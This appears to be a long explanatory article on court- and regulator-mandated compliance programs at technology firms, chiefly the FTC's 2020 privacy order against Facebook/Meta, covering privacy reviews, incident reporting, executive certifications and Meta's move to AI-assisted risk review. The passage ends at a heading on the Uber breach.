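# Court- and regulator-mandated compliance programs at technology firms

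## How a company comes under a mandated compliance program

A mandated compliance program is a set of internal rules, staff, reviews and reports that a regulator or a court requires a company to run, usually because the company has broken the law or an earlier promise. The company writes the rules and employs most of the people who apply them. It must also keep records of its decisions, have executives sign statements about them, and let an outside professional and the regulator examine the program. The regulator can go to court if the company neglects the program.

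Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Apple have all operated under some form of mandated compliance program in the United States. Facebook, now Meta, agreed to one of the most detailed in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. The settlement was announced in July 2019, and the order behind the program, called the 2020 order here, took effect in April 2020. Such programs are also among the closest working precedents for holding AI developers to the safety commitments they publish.

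### What the FTC can and cannot punish

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (2025) gives working definitions of both terms in an overview of its powers. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company that tells users their contacts are private and then publishes those contacts has deceived its users, whether or not any privacy statute covers contacts.

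The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Congress authorized civil penalties for narrower offences: breaking a specific FTC rule, breaking certain statutes (such as the one on children's online privacy), knowingly doing what the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else, and violating an order that already binds the company. When none of these applies, the main thing the FTC can obtain is the order itself.

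Most companies come under a mandated compliance program by consent. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may then sign an agreement in which it admits no liability, accepts a final order and gives up its right to appeal. The FTC takes public comments for thirty days, then decides whether to make the order final. Once the order is final, each violation exposes the company to a civil penalty, but the government must sue in federal district court to obtain one, and the judge sets the amount. According to the IAPP (2017), an association of privacy professionals, companies sign because they avoid admitting liability and because the terms tend to be milder than those that would follow a defeat at trial.

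A compliance duty can also come from a court judgment or a statute, and its source affects how it is enforced. If a company violates an FTC order, the government has to bring a new lawsuit and prove the violation before a judge awards penalties. A court can enforce its own judgment, including the consent judgments common in antitrust, by holding the company in contempt. A statute binds every company within its scope, even those with no earlier misconduct, and the legislature chooses the enforcer, which may be the FTC, another agency or a state attorney general.

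### From security programs to privacy programs

The FTC's first data-security cases, in the early 2000s, concerned companies that had promised good security and not delivered it. In 2005, according to the advocacy group CDT (2017), the FTC began claiming that poor security could be unfair even if a company had promised nothing. CDT counted more than sixty security actions over fifteen years. The typical order required a comprehensive information security program and an outside assessment every two years. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, studied 47 of these cases and found that the wording of the orders changed little over most of two decades, although the companies and their failings differed widely.

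The FTC applied the same model to privacy in its case over Google Buzz, a social network that Google launched inside Gmail in 2010. The FTC said in March 2011 that some Gmail users who chose "Nah, go to my inbox" over "Sweet! Check out Buzz" were enrolled in parts of Buzz anyway. It also said that Google did not adequately warn those who joined that the people they emailed most would become public by default. Google received thousands of complaints, some from people whose frequent contacts included ex-spouses or patients. The settlement barred further misrepresentations and required a comprehensive privacy program, the first in any FTC order, with outside audits every two years for 20 years. The law firm Hunton contrasted this with the security programs in earlier orders. A security program keeps outsiders away from data, while a privacy program also covers what the company itself does with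 it. Google paid nothing, Digital Trends reported at the time, but any later violation could cost it up to $16,000.

All these orders relied on the word "reasonable", which went untested for years because companies settled. LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, fought its case instead. *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018), the opinion of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, describes the case. Someone had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy, and the manager's shared folder exposed a 1,718-page file with personal details of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and test codes. Tiversa, a security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. In 2009, after LabMD turned it down, Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC. The FTC issued a complaint in 2013. Its in-house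 judge dismissed the case because the agency had not shown that the lapse caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. In 2016 the commissioners reversed the dismissal and ordered LabMD, by then out of business, to install a security program that met their standard of reasonableness. The order would have run until at least 2036.

The Eleventh Circuit vacated the FTC's data security order against LabMD in June 2018, ruling only that the order was unenforceable. The order required LabMD to rebuild its security to meet what the court called an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", without telling it to stop any particular act. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* identifies that phrase as the core of the ruling. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, a trial judge asked to enforce the order would have had to invent its content and could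 not have told whether LabMD was complying.

The LabMD decision binds federal courts in only three states, and a company that signs a consent order gives up its right to appeal. But *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data-security consent orders had wording similar to the LabMD order. A company bound by one of them could still argue, if the government sought penalties, that no judge could tell a reasonable program from an unreasonable one.

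The FTC made its data security orders more specific in 2019. In a January 2020 post for the FTC, Andrew Smith, then its consumer protection director, described seven orders from that year against companies as different as the credit bureau Equifax and a children's games site. The orders still required a general security program, but they also named safeguards aimed at the failures in each complaint, such as access controls, encryption and yearly training. Assessors had to identify the evidence behind their conclusions, and the FTC could refuse to re-approve one who did poor work. Senior officers had to certify compliance every year, a requirement Smith defended by pointing to securities law. He also cited a study in which companies with an IT executive in top management had about 35% fewer breach reports. This is modest evidence that attention from the top improves security, because careful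 firms might show the same pattern without any order. According to Lawfare's *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, a 2007 order used "reasonable" or "reasonably" three times in describing the required program, and the new orders dropped both words from their security terms.

### Facebook, from the 2012 order to the 2020 order

Facebook's first order was of the older type. In 2012 the company settled FTC allegations that it had misled users about how much of their data it shared with third-party apps and how much control they had over the sharing. The order barred such misrepresentations and required Facebook to run a "reasonably designed" privacy program that addressed the risks of giving app developers access to users' data. It also required outside assessments, which the accounting firm PwC carried out.

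Much of the sharing happened through friends. When someone installed an app, Facebook could give its developer data about that person's friends, even if they had never installed it. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook could still share the data of friends who chose the most restrictive sharing settings unless they also found a separate app settings page and opted out there. Facebook added a warning to its main privacy page in May 2012 and, the agency alleged, removed it four months after the order became final. In April 2014 the company announced that it would stop giving developers friends' data, but it told developers with existing apps that they had another year. The FTC alleged that the sharing continued until at least June 2018.

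Aleksandr Kogan, a developer who worked with the data analytics company Cambridge Analytica, used this channel. In March 2018, press reports that the firm had used Facebook data for political profiling led the FTC to investigate Facebook. The agency also accused Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its former chief executive, Alexander Nix, of deceptively harvesting information from millions of users. It announced these separate cases on the same day as the Facebook settlement, and Kogan and Nix settled.

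The Justice Department sued Facebook itself on 24 July 2019 over breaches of the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) lists three: misrepresenting how far users could control their privacy and what steps that took, misrepresenting what information third parties could get, and failing to maintain a privacy program reasonably designed to address the risks. In support of the third, the government alleged that Facebook was more lenient with developers who broke its rules when they brought in significant revenue. The government also alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers for account security and then used them for advertising, which it charged as an ordinary Section 5 deception, a violation that carries no fine.

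Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC included a $5 billion penalty. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), the three commissioners who approved the settlement, wrote in *In re Facebook, Inc* that this was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. According to the Justice Department's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019), the FTC counted roughly 900 million views of Facebook pages that carried allegedly deceptive statements and treated each view as one violation, which comes to about $5.56 per violation. The previous record in an FTC case was $168 million.

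The FTC's commissioners approved the Facebook settlement 3-2, with Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter dissenting. Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal district court in Washington approved it on 23 April 2020, and the FTC issued its new order four days later. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Kelly's review was narrow. According to the Justice Department, a court asked to enter a consent settlement checks that it is fair, adequate, reasonable and consistent with the public interest, and may not reject it merely because the government could have obtained better terms.

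The court's order imposed the penalty, required Facebook to accept a rewritten FTC order, and gave the Justice Department the same monitoring rights as the FTC. The judge kept jurisdiction to enforce the court's order. The compliance program itself is in the FTC's order, which lasts 20 years, and a new federal complaint alleging a violation generally restarts that term. When the FTC tried to tighten the program in 2023, a dispute arose over whether the agency or the court could change it.

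### The case for settling

Simons and his two colleagues defended the deal by comparing it with what the FTC could reasonably expect to win at trial. They cited the suit against the satellite broadcaster Dish Network, in which the court had awarded the largest civil penalty in any litigated FTC consumer case. The theoretical maximum penalty exceeded $727 billion, but the court, which found years of careless and reckless conduct, awarded $168 million, about 12% of Dish's profits.

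A court grants an injunction to remedy the violations that the government has proved and to prevent similar ones. The FTC had not alleged, and could not have proved, that the structure of Facebook's board was illegal, so a judge would have had little ground to redesign it. Facebook could agree to a new board committee, but a court would very probably not have ordered one. LabMD's case also suggests that consent matters, since the FTC imposed a program without the company's agreement and an appeals court overturned it. Relying on consent, however, gives the company a say in the terms.

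The majority compared a signed agreement with their own forecast of what litigation would achieve, and they could not show how much more Facebook might have conceded with a trial approaching. They also released Facebook, its officers and its directors from all claims that they had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including violations the FTC had not discovered, and from the Section 5 consumer claims that the agency already knew about. The release did not cover unknown Section 5 claims, but a first deception usually carries no fine, so it covered most of what could have cost Facebook money. Simons and colleagues answered that releases are a normal part of settlements and that a yearlong investigation had left them comfortable with this one.

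The program that Facebook accepted has five working parts. Drawing on the FTC's fact sheet and the text of the order, and following the path that information takes, they are:

1. Product review: before Facebook launches or changes a product, service or practice, staff assess the privacy risks and record their decision, with a fuller written statement where the risk is material.
2. Officers: designated compliance officers gather these reviews into a quarterly report for the chief executive and the assessor. They and the chief executive also certify to the FTC that the company complies.
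3. Board committee: independent directors hear from management each quarter and meet the assessor without management in the room.
4. Assessor: an outside professional, whom Facebook selects and the FTC can reject, tests the program and reports on it every two years.
5. Regulator: the FTC and the Justice Department receive the certifications, assessments and incident reports, can demand documents and testimony, and can go to court over a violation.

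## Reviewing products before launch and reporting incidents

The 2020 order gave Facebook 180 days, until late October 2020, to put its privacy program in place. Part VII of the order starts with a company-wide risk assessment, in which staff must write down, at least once every twelve months, the internal and external risks to users' information in each area of the business. The FTC's examples of these areas include employee training, dealings with developers, data sharing with Facebook's own affiliates, product design and marketing. This information includes names, phone numbers, photos, birth dates, IP addresses, location precise enough to identify a street, and anything on a profile that a user has restricted through a privacy setting.

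Facebook must then design safeguards for the material risks it has found, with each safeguard based on how much information is at risk, how sensitive it is and how likely the harm is. Facebook still makes most of the judgments, since it finds the risks, decides which are material and picks the remedy. The order sets specific requirements in a few areas, mostly where Facebook had failed before. Outside app developers must certify every year that they follow Facebook's platform terms, and must state what they use each type of data for. A developer who doesn't has at most 30 days to comply before losing access. When Facebook punishes a developer for breaking the terms, it may consider only the severity of the violation, the developer's malice or past violations, and the law. This rule forbids the leniency toward high-revenue developers that the government alleged in 2019.

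Facebook must also test its safeguards at least once a year and adjust the program in light of the results.

### Privacy review

Facebook must carry out a privacy review before it implements any new or modified product, service or practice that involves users' information. The order sets no minimum size for a change. Reviewers assess the privacy risks, the safeguards that control them, and whether users get sufficient notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. Staff then record what Facebook launched, which safeguards it added, and whether the reviewers approved it, approved it with conditions or rejected it. The order calls the reviewers' conclusion a "decision or recommendation" and does not expressly forbid Facebook from launching something they advised against. The general duty to control material risks would still apply to such a launch, and the record would show that managers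 overrode the reviewers' advice.

When a change presents a material risk, staff must also write a Privacy Review Statement. The FTC's examples of such changes include a completely new product, a material change in how Facebook collects, uses or shares information, anything directed to minors, and anything involving health, financial or biometric data. The statement must describe:

- the types of information involved, and how Facebook will use, keep and share them
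- the notice that users get, and how they consent, if they do
- the risks
- the existing safeguards, and whether the product needs new ones
- any other known safeguard that would have reduced the risks but that Facebook did not adopt, with the reason for each

The last item is the most demanding because it requires a team to record the safer design it rejected. Without it, an outsider reading the file would see only the protections Facebook chose, not the alternatives. However, it covers only safeguards the team knows about, so a team that never looked for a better design has nothing to list.

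Each quarter, the designated compliance officers send the chief executive and the assessor a report that summarizes the quarter's Privacy Review Statements and discusses in detail the material risks and how Facebook addressed them. One appendix contains every statement in full, and another lists every privacy decision, including those on changes too minor to need a statement.

### One invented feature, from risk to quarterly report

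Suppose Facebook wants to add a feature called Running Partners, which introduces users to others who run nearby at similar hours. Facebook's latest yearly assessment lists the reuse of location data in new products as a material risk. As a safeguard, the company already deletes precise location records after 30 days.

The product team submits the feature for review in February. Running Partners would use street-level location for a new purpose, which is a material change, so the team has to write a Privacy Review Statement. The statement describes the data, the notice, the consent screen and the main risk, which is that a stranger who sees a few routes can work out where someone lives, because most runs start and end at the runner's front door. The 30-day deletion rule does not prevent this, because a week of routes is enough. The reviewers ask for a new safeguard that hides the first and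 last 500 metres of every route.

One engineer had proposed a stronger protection, which was to match runners by town and show no routes. The team rejected the idea because it would produce poor matches in large cities, and the statement must record both the proposal and the reason for rejecting it. The reviewers approve the feature on condition that the route-hiding works, and Running Partners launches in March.

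The compliance officers include the case in their first-quarter report, which the FTC receives only if it asks for a copy. If the board's privacy committee meets on 30 April, the assessor must have the full statement and the list of decisions by 9 April, and the summary by 16 April. Facebook must review Running Partners before launch, but it need not show that review to anyone outside the company until the quarterly report, when people have already been using the feature for weeks.

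### What counts as a covered incident

Part IX of the order requires Facebook to report incidents in which user data is improperly accessed or shared. Suppose a fitness app has permission to read its users' routes, and its developer sells the routes of 800 users to a data broker, against Facebook's platform terms. If Facebook confirms this on 1 July, it must report to the FTC and the assessor by 31 July. The report must give, as far as possible, the dates, the causes, the types of information, the number of users affected and what Facebook has done so far. Facebook must then update the report every 30 days until it has finished investigating and put every remedy in place. Under Part VII, it must also reassess the related risks within 30 days of confirming the incident and test the relevant safeguards within 30 days of resolving it.

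The reporting duty is narrower than the FTC's 2019 announcement of the settlement suggested. The announcement described it as covering incidents that compromised the data of 500 or more users, but the order covers only those in which an outside party obtained, used or shared the data in violation of Facebook's platform terms. If a bug in Running Partners showed 800 people's unhidden routes to other runners, those runners would have broken no terms, so by the order's wording Facebook would not have to report the bug under Part IX. The definition is less clear about hackers who never accepted any terms. Facebook's 30 days to report start only when it verifies the incident, so a slow investigation delays the first report.

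### How Meta has run the reviews

In May 2023, Meta (called Facebook until October 2021) reported that it reviewed an average of 1,200 products and features a month for privacy. The figure appears in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy*, its reply to the FTC's criticism of the program. *Privacy progress update*, Meta's current description of the program, gives an average of 1,800 a month, but that figure covers a process that now includes risks other than privacy. At the 2023 rate, a quarterly report would list about 3,600 decisions, and an assessor who receives the list three weeks before a committee meeting could realistically study only a sample.

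Neither figure shows how many proposals the reviewers changed or stopped, which would be better evidence that reviews make a difference. The number of reviews could be high whether reviewers examine proposals carefully or teams merely fill in a form before launch.

Meta says it handles the volume of reviews by reusing decisions. It has written hundreds of standard requirements into its review system, such as one that staff delete a user's data within a set period after a request. When a product raises a question that no requirement covers, as some AI products do, senior specialists decide it and turn their decision into a new requirement. This makes decisions on similar cases consistent, but a poor decision can affect every later product under the same requirement.

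In one version of its *Privacy Progress Update*, Meta said it expected its investment in the privacy program to pass $5 billion by the end of 2023 and had assigned more than 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its infrastructure. Another version gave a total of more than $8 billion since 2019 and over 3,000 people who focused primarily on privacy.

### Tracing data after it enters the system

A Privacy Review Statement has to describe how Facebook will use, keep and share information, and staff can only do this accurately if they know where the information goes. A leaked memo suggested that in 2021 they often did not know. Privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising system team wrote the memo, according to Computing's *Facebook has no idea what most of its user data is used*. The news site Motherboard reported on it in *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai,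 2022) and retyped the text to protect its source (FlowingData, 2022).

Facebook engineers wrote that they had "built systems with open borders" and did not have enough control over how those systems used data. As a result, they said, they "can't confidently make controlled policy changes or external commitments", such as a promise not to use a certain kind of data for a certain purpose. They added that regulators expected exactly that kind of promise, which raised the risk that Facebook would misrepresent what it did.

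Engineers call this the problem of data lineage, which means tracing a piece of data from where a company collects it through every table, copy and program that later uses it. In the invented example, the statement for Running Partners might promise that Facebook will use routes only to match runners. If another team copied the routes into a table that feeds the advertising system, the promise would be false, and the people who wrote the statement might never find out. A review of the feature's design would not reveal the problem, because the design was sound.

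The memo came from one team, about a year after the order took effect, and engineers who want resources for a rebuild have reason to stress how bad things are. But a witness questioned by the FTC described a similar problem. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, issued in 2023 when the agency proposed to tighten the order, quotes the witness as saying that to establish "for sure that this data was never used in this feature", one had to work down a "long tail" of less-used systems. The FTC withheld most of its findings on the review program from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how widespread it thought the problem was.

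Meta's own engineers later gave a similar diagnosis, writing in an engineering post that the company needed to rely less on people auditing data flows at single points and more on controls built into the software (Meta, 2024). Meta built a system called Policy Zones, which attaches restrictions to data, such as limits on the purposes for which programs may use it, and enforces them as the programs run. Engineers had traditionally traced data with hand-drawn diagrams and spreadsheets, which could not keep up with billions of lines of changing code (Meta, 2025). By October 2025, Meta was claiming in *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) that its lineage system continuously maps data flows across its entire infrastructure. If this is accurate, it removes much of the problem in the memo, but the claim comes from a company blog, and an outside test would be stronger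 evidence.

### Handing reviews to software

In 2025 the broadcaster NPR reported that internal documents showed a plan to automate 90% of Meta's risk assessments with AI. IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* describes the plan and the company's reply. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" that identified the risks and the measures required before launch. The plan would apply to privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

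Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed part of NPR's account in a June 2025 interview, IAPP's *Meta's risk evolution*. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people had written rules in advance for decisions that did not need discussion, such as those on deleting data, and software would apply them. Staff would handle whatever the software flagged or the rules did not cover. Sherman confirmed other parts of NPR's account, including the questionnaire and the instant result.

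The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as a decision. Sherman is right that a person who writes a deletion rule has made a decision, and software that applies the rule consistently may do better than a tired reviewer. But a person or program must still judge whether each new feature fits an existing rule, and the facts for that judgment come from the team that wants to launch. The team behind Running Partners could truthfully answer that it uses location data with consent and deletes it after 30 days. Software that matched those answers to existing rules might approve the feature without anyone asking whether it reveals where a runner lives.

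By March 2026 the plan had become the normal process. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI does a first pass "in most cases". It fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements and scans proposals and code for problems. Experts check its accuracy and spend more of their time on new or high-impact cases. Meta now conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and wants manual review to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti wrote that the results were clear, but gave no error rate or comparison with human reviewers.

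Part VII does not require a person to carry out privacy reviews. It requires Meta to adjust its program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods", which gives the company an argument for automating reviews. But the order also requires each review to assess the risks, and it is unclear whether a quick match against existing rules counts as an assessment when a product is new in a way the rules were not written to cover.

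In October 2025 Protti also told employees in Meta's risk organization that the company was eliminating roles there. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, drawing on a Business Insider report, put the number at more than 100, while Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, wrote that the company had not specified it. The cuts affected product risk program managers and a shared services team, among others, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. Protti said Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process and no longer needed as many roles. A cut of about 100 is small compared with the 3,000 people Meta has counted in privacy work, although the two figures may cover different groups. Part VII sets no minimum staffing, so the cuts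 do not by themselves breach the order, but they leave fewer people to catch what the software misses.

### Two coding errors from before the program

Two known privacy failures at Facebook in these years came from coding mistakes. In both, Facebook had announced a rule to users, but its software applied the rule to only some people.

Messenger Kids is a chat and video app that Facebook launched in December 2017 for children under 13. Facebook told parents that their children could connect only with contacts the parents had approved. When a child on an Android device started a group text chat by selecting several contacts at once, the app checked that each contact was approved for that child but not for the other contacts, so two children whose parents had never approved the connection could end up in the same chat. This happened to 5,658 users between June 2018 and 2 July 2019. Facebook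 found out when an employee who worked on the app noticed that his own child was talking to an unapproved contact, and fixed the error within a day.

The investigation uncovered a separate problem with video calls. In November 2018 Facebook let users of its main Messenger app add people to an ongoing call, and wrote code to keep Messenger Kids users out of such calls. On 12 November a Messenger engineer accidentally deleted part of that code on Apple devices. An engineer on the children's app found the deletion in January 2019 and repaired it without realizing that it had let children talk to people their parents had not approved. In May 2019 a Messenger engineer made a similar mistake on Android, which lasted until about 2 July. The two errors led 3,625 users to take part in video calls with unapproved contacts, and some of these users were also affected by the text chat error. Facebook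 told the FTC about both the video and text chat problems on 15 July 2019, nine days before the agency announced the settlement. Meta later said that all the unapproved contacts were friends of approved ones and that it had told the parents who their children had been chatting with.

The second failure concerned apps that people had stopped using. In March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica reports, Mark Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would cut off an app's access to a person's information if they had not used the app for three months. Facebook began introducing the limit the next month. One of its engineers wrote at the time that the team had made "2 years worth of changes" in about three weeks.

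Facebook's software sometimes checked the wrong user's activity. An app that asks Facebook for data presents an access token, a digital key belonging to a particular user. Facebook checked whether the token's owner had used the app in the past 90 days, but an app could use one person's token to request a friend's data. Suppose Ann still plays a game that her friend Ben gave up a year ago. Facebook refused requests made with Ben's token. But if the game used Ann's token to ask for Ben's birthday, Facebook provided it because Ann was active, as long as Ben had once authorized the game to have it and allowed Ann to see it.

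An engineer on Facebook's login team noticed the gap on 16 June 2020. Facebook reported it to the FTC on 29 June and announced it on 1 July. The gap had existed since the limit began in April 2018. By the FTC's account, it affected about 17.4 million users, and about 1,300 apps received their data between June 2019 and July 2020. For most of these users, the apps apparently requested only details that rarely change, such as a birthday or hometown. For about 1.6 million, the apps requested details that do change, and some of these requests reached private photos (95,587 users), friends lists (49,106) or videos (7,574).

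Facebook's representative testified that the engineers would not have known to test for the gap. This is a weak excuse, since Cambridge Analytica's data had also come through friends, and the company was writing the limit in response to that scandal. Meta has a better argument about the harm. It says that no app received data against a user's privacy settings, and that the apps only kept access for longer than Facebook's voluntary limit allowed. But Facebook's settings page told users that expired apps "can't receive additional non-public information", which was untrue for these users. Meta (2024) replied in its formal response to the FTC that it had never told users its products would be free of bugs.

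The FTC later cited both errors as grounds for tightening the order. They are weak evidence about the mandated program, because both arose, came to light and were fixed before October 2020, when the program had to be running. They are better evidence about the older program under the 2012 order, which was in force when Facebook wrote the faulty code. The expired-apps error did overlap with the first weeks of the 2020 order, whose ban on misleading users about privacy had no 180-day delay. Whether Facebook misled users in those weeks is a separate question from whether privacy review works.

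The errors still help show which part of the new program could have caught them. A privacy review would probably have approved either feature, because the plans were sound: parents choose the contacts, and unused apps lose access. Review would also miss an accidental code deletion, because the engineer would not know to submit it. The order's yearly testing of safeguards is the more relevant protection, provided that testers try unusual cases, such as a chat among three children or a request made through a friend. The FTC learned of both errors because Facebook chose to report them. Even with the program fully running, neither would have been a covered incident under the wording of Part IX, because no outside party had broken Facebook's platform terms.

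## Compliance officers and signed certifications

Under the 2020 order, the chief executive and the designated compliance officers are accountable to the FTC and sign the certifications. When an engineer finds a fault like the one in Messenger Kids, the information has to pass through several people before it reaches any of them.

### How the order protects the officers

Part VII requires Facebook to designate one or more qualified employees as compliance officers, including its Chief Privacy Officer for Product. A board committee of independent directors must approve them, and Facebook can remove an officer only with a majority vote of that committee. Mark Zuckerberg therefore cannot alone replace an officer who refuses to sign a certification.

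The protection covers little beyond the post. The order does not set the officers' pay, budget, staff or reporting line. Unlike the assessor, the officers have no right to meet the committee without management present. The vote also does not protect an officer who resigns, as several of Twitter's senior compliance staff did in 2022.

The officers are also managers. Michel Protti, who announced the 2025 job cuts in Meta's risk organization, was Chief Privacy Officer for Product when the program began. The committee's vote makes him harder to dismiss, but he still has to carry out the company's staffing decisions.

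### What the signers state

Part XI of the order, as the FTC issued it, requires the chief executive and the compliance officers to sign a certification on the company's behalf every quarter and a broader one every year. They have 45 days from the end of the quarter, or until the committee's first meeting about that quarter if it comes sooner. The duty began after the order's first anniversary. On the most natural reading, the first certification covered July to September 2021 and was due by mid-November, more than 18 months after the order took effect.

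The quarterly certification covers only the privacy program. The annual one covers the whole order, including the ban on misleading users, the deadlines for deleting their data and the limits on using security phone numbers for advertising. Each contains two statements:

- The company has done what the order requires "in all material respects".
- The company is "not aware" of any material noncompliance that it has not corrected or disclosed to the FTC.

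The order does not define "material", so Facebook is the first to judge which failures matter. Under the second statement, the company can leave out a serious failure that it found and fixed before the signing date. This rewards quick repairs, but the FTC may never learn of the failure unless it was a covered incident or the agency asks. The first statement is stricter because it has to be true of the whole quarter.

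The order also limits what the signers may base their statements on. For the quarterly certification, the chief executive "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely on" his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from "knowledgeable personnel" who implement the program, and his review of the summaries in the quarterly privacy report together with any material issues in covered incident reports. For the annual certification, he also reviews the written privacy program. The compliance officers rely on similar sources but must consider material issues from the full quarterly report, not only its summaries.

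The assessor's findings are not among the listed documents, so a weakness the assessor discovers affects the certification only if a signer hears about it, which makes it personal knowledge, or if it appears in one of those documents. The annual certification covers everything, but the sub-certifications cover only Part VII, so no lower-level employee has to vouch in writing for the timely deletion of data that falls outside the privacy program.

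Simons and colleagues argued in 2019 that the settlement would make it much harder for Zuckerberg to "claim plausible deniability" about privacy. That is true for anything in the summaries, because he has to review them. For problems that don't appear in the summaries or the other listed sources, the reliance clause gives him a defense he would not have had if the order had required him to make reasonable inquiries.

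### How a known problem can miss the signer

Running Partners, the invented feature for runners, launched in March with both ends of every route hidden. In May an engineer finds that another team's database holds full copies of the routes, including the start and end points, and that some are older than the 30-day limit. She files a bug report. Her manager gives it low priority because no user has complained and nobody outside the company has seen the data.

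In July the compliance office asks the product's director for a sub-certification. The director asks his team leaders whether they know of any compliance problems. The engineer's manager thinks of the database as a bug and doesn't mention it, so the director signs the sub-certification.

The quarterly report does not include the Privacy Review Statement for Running Partners, because it summarizes only statements written between April and June and that one was in the previous report. The leak of routes from one internal system to another is not a covered incident, because no outside party was involved. The chief executive therefore finds no problem in any of his sources and signs the certification.

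If the failure is material, the first statement is false. The second, about what the company is aware of, may also be false because one of its engineers knew of the failure. The company has broken Part VII and could face a penalty, even though the director and the chief executive both believed what they signed.

Other parts of the order make this less likely. Facebook must train all employees every year, including on what the order requires, so the engineer should have some idea that her discovery is more than a bug. Facebook must also keep for five years any document that calls its compliance into question, and the FTC can demand documents on 14 days' notice. Those records would help the FTC reconstruct what happened, but it would first need a reason to request them.

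The FTC could have given Facebook employees a way to report problems to it directly. Kelley Drye (2019), a law firm that analyzed the settlement, pointed out that the agency's agreement with Equifax, announced the same week, gave employees an email address for sending security complaints to the FTC and set up a process for handling and escalating them. The firm called this "notably absent" from Facebook's settlement. It would have let the engineer go around her manager. The FTC can interview any Facebook employee who agrees to talk, but it has to find the right employee first.

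### When a false signature is a crime

Simons and colleagues wrote that false certifications would expose Zuckerberg and the officers to civil and criminal penalties, citing only 18 U.S.C. § 1001. That statute makes it a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government. It covers unsworn statements, which matters because the order requires some filings, such as the company's initial compliance report, to be sworn under penalty of perjury but does not say the same of the certifications.

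If the engineer emails Zuckerberg about the copied routes, and Zuckerberg signs the certification knowing that the failure is serious and uncorrected, he could be committing a crime. Carelessness or a mistaken belief that the problem was minor would not be enough. Courts treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors generally have to show that a person believed a fact was very probably true and took active steps to avoid confirming it. A chief executive who reads exactly what the order requires would be hard to convict on that theory.

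No prosecution for a false certification under the 2020 order, or any other FTC privacy order, appears to have become public. This could mean that the certifications have been true, that false ones have gone undetected, or that prosecutors could not prove what a signer knew.

### What happened with financial certifications

The FTC's certifications resemble those that Congress required in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in each quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Section 906 adds criminal penalties of up to 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report and up to 20 for doing so willfully.

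Unlike Part XI, Section 302 also requires signers to state that they are responsible for the company's controls, that they designed those controls so that important information reaches them, and that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and about any fraud, however small, involving managers or others with a significant role in the controls. Financial executives therefore vouch for the process by which they learn of problems, whereas signers under the 2020 order vouch for the privacy program and are entitled to trust the process that informs them.

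Research on whether the act improved reporting is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, compared two ways managers make profits look better. Managers can adjust accounting estimates, such as how much customers will fail to pay, or change the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Manipulation through accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions increased after 2002. Executives seem to have moved away from the method that auditors and prosecutors could more easily challenge.

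Even the improvement in accounting is hard to attribute to the signatures, because the same act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to report on their internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse. A narrower test comes from June 2002, weeks before the act passed, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of nearly a thousand large companies to swear to their past accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant difference in how the stock market treated companies whose executives certified on time and those whose executives did not. Investors apparently learned little from the signatures. The study does not show whether preparing to sign made executives check more carefully, which would be the main benefit of a privacy certification.

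The first prosecution of a chief executive under the act also failed. In 2003 prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, over a large accounting fraud, including false certifications. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Prosecutors could not convince the jury even with five insiders and falsified accounts, so they would probably find it harder still to prove that an executive knew about a fault in a privacy program.

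### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

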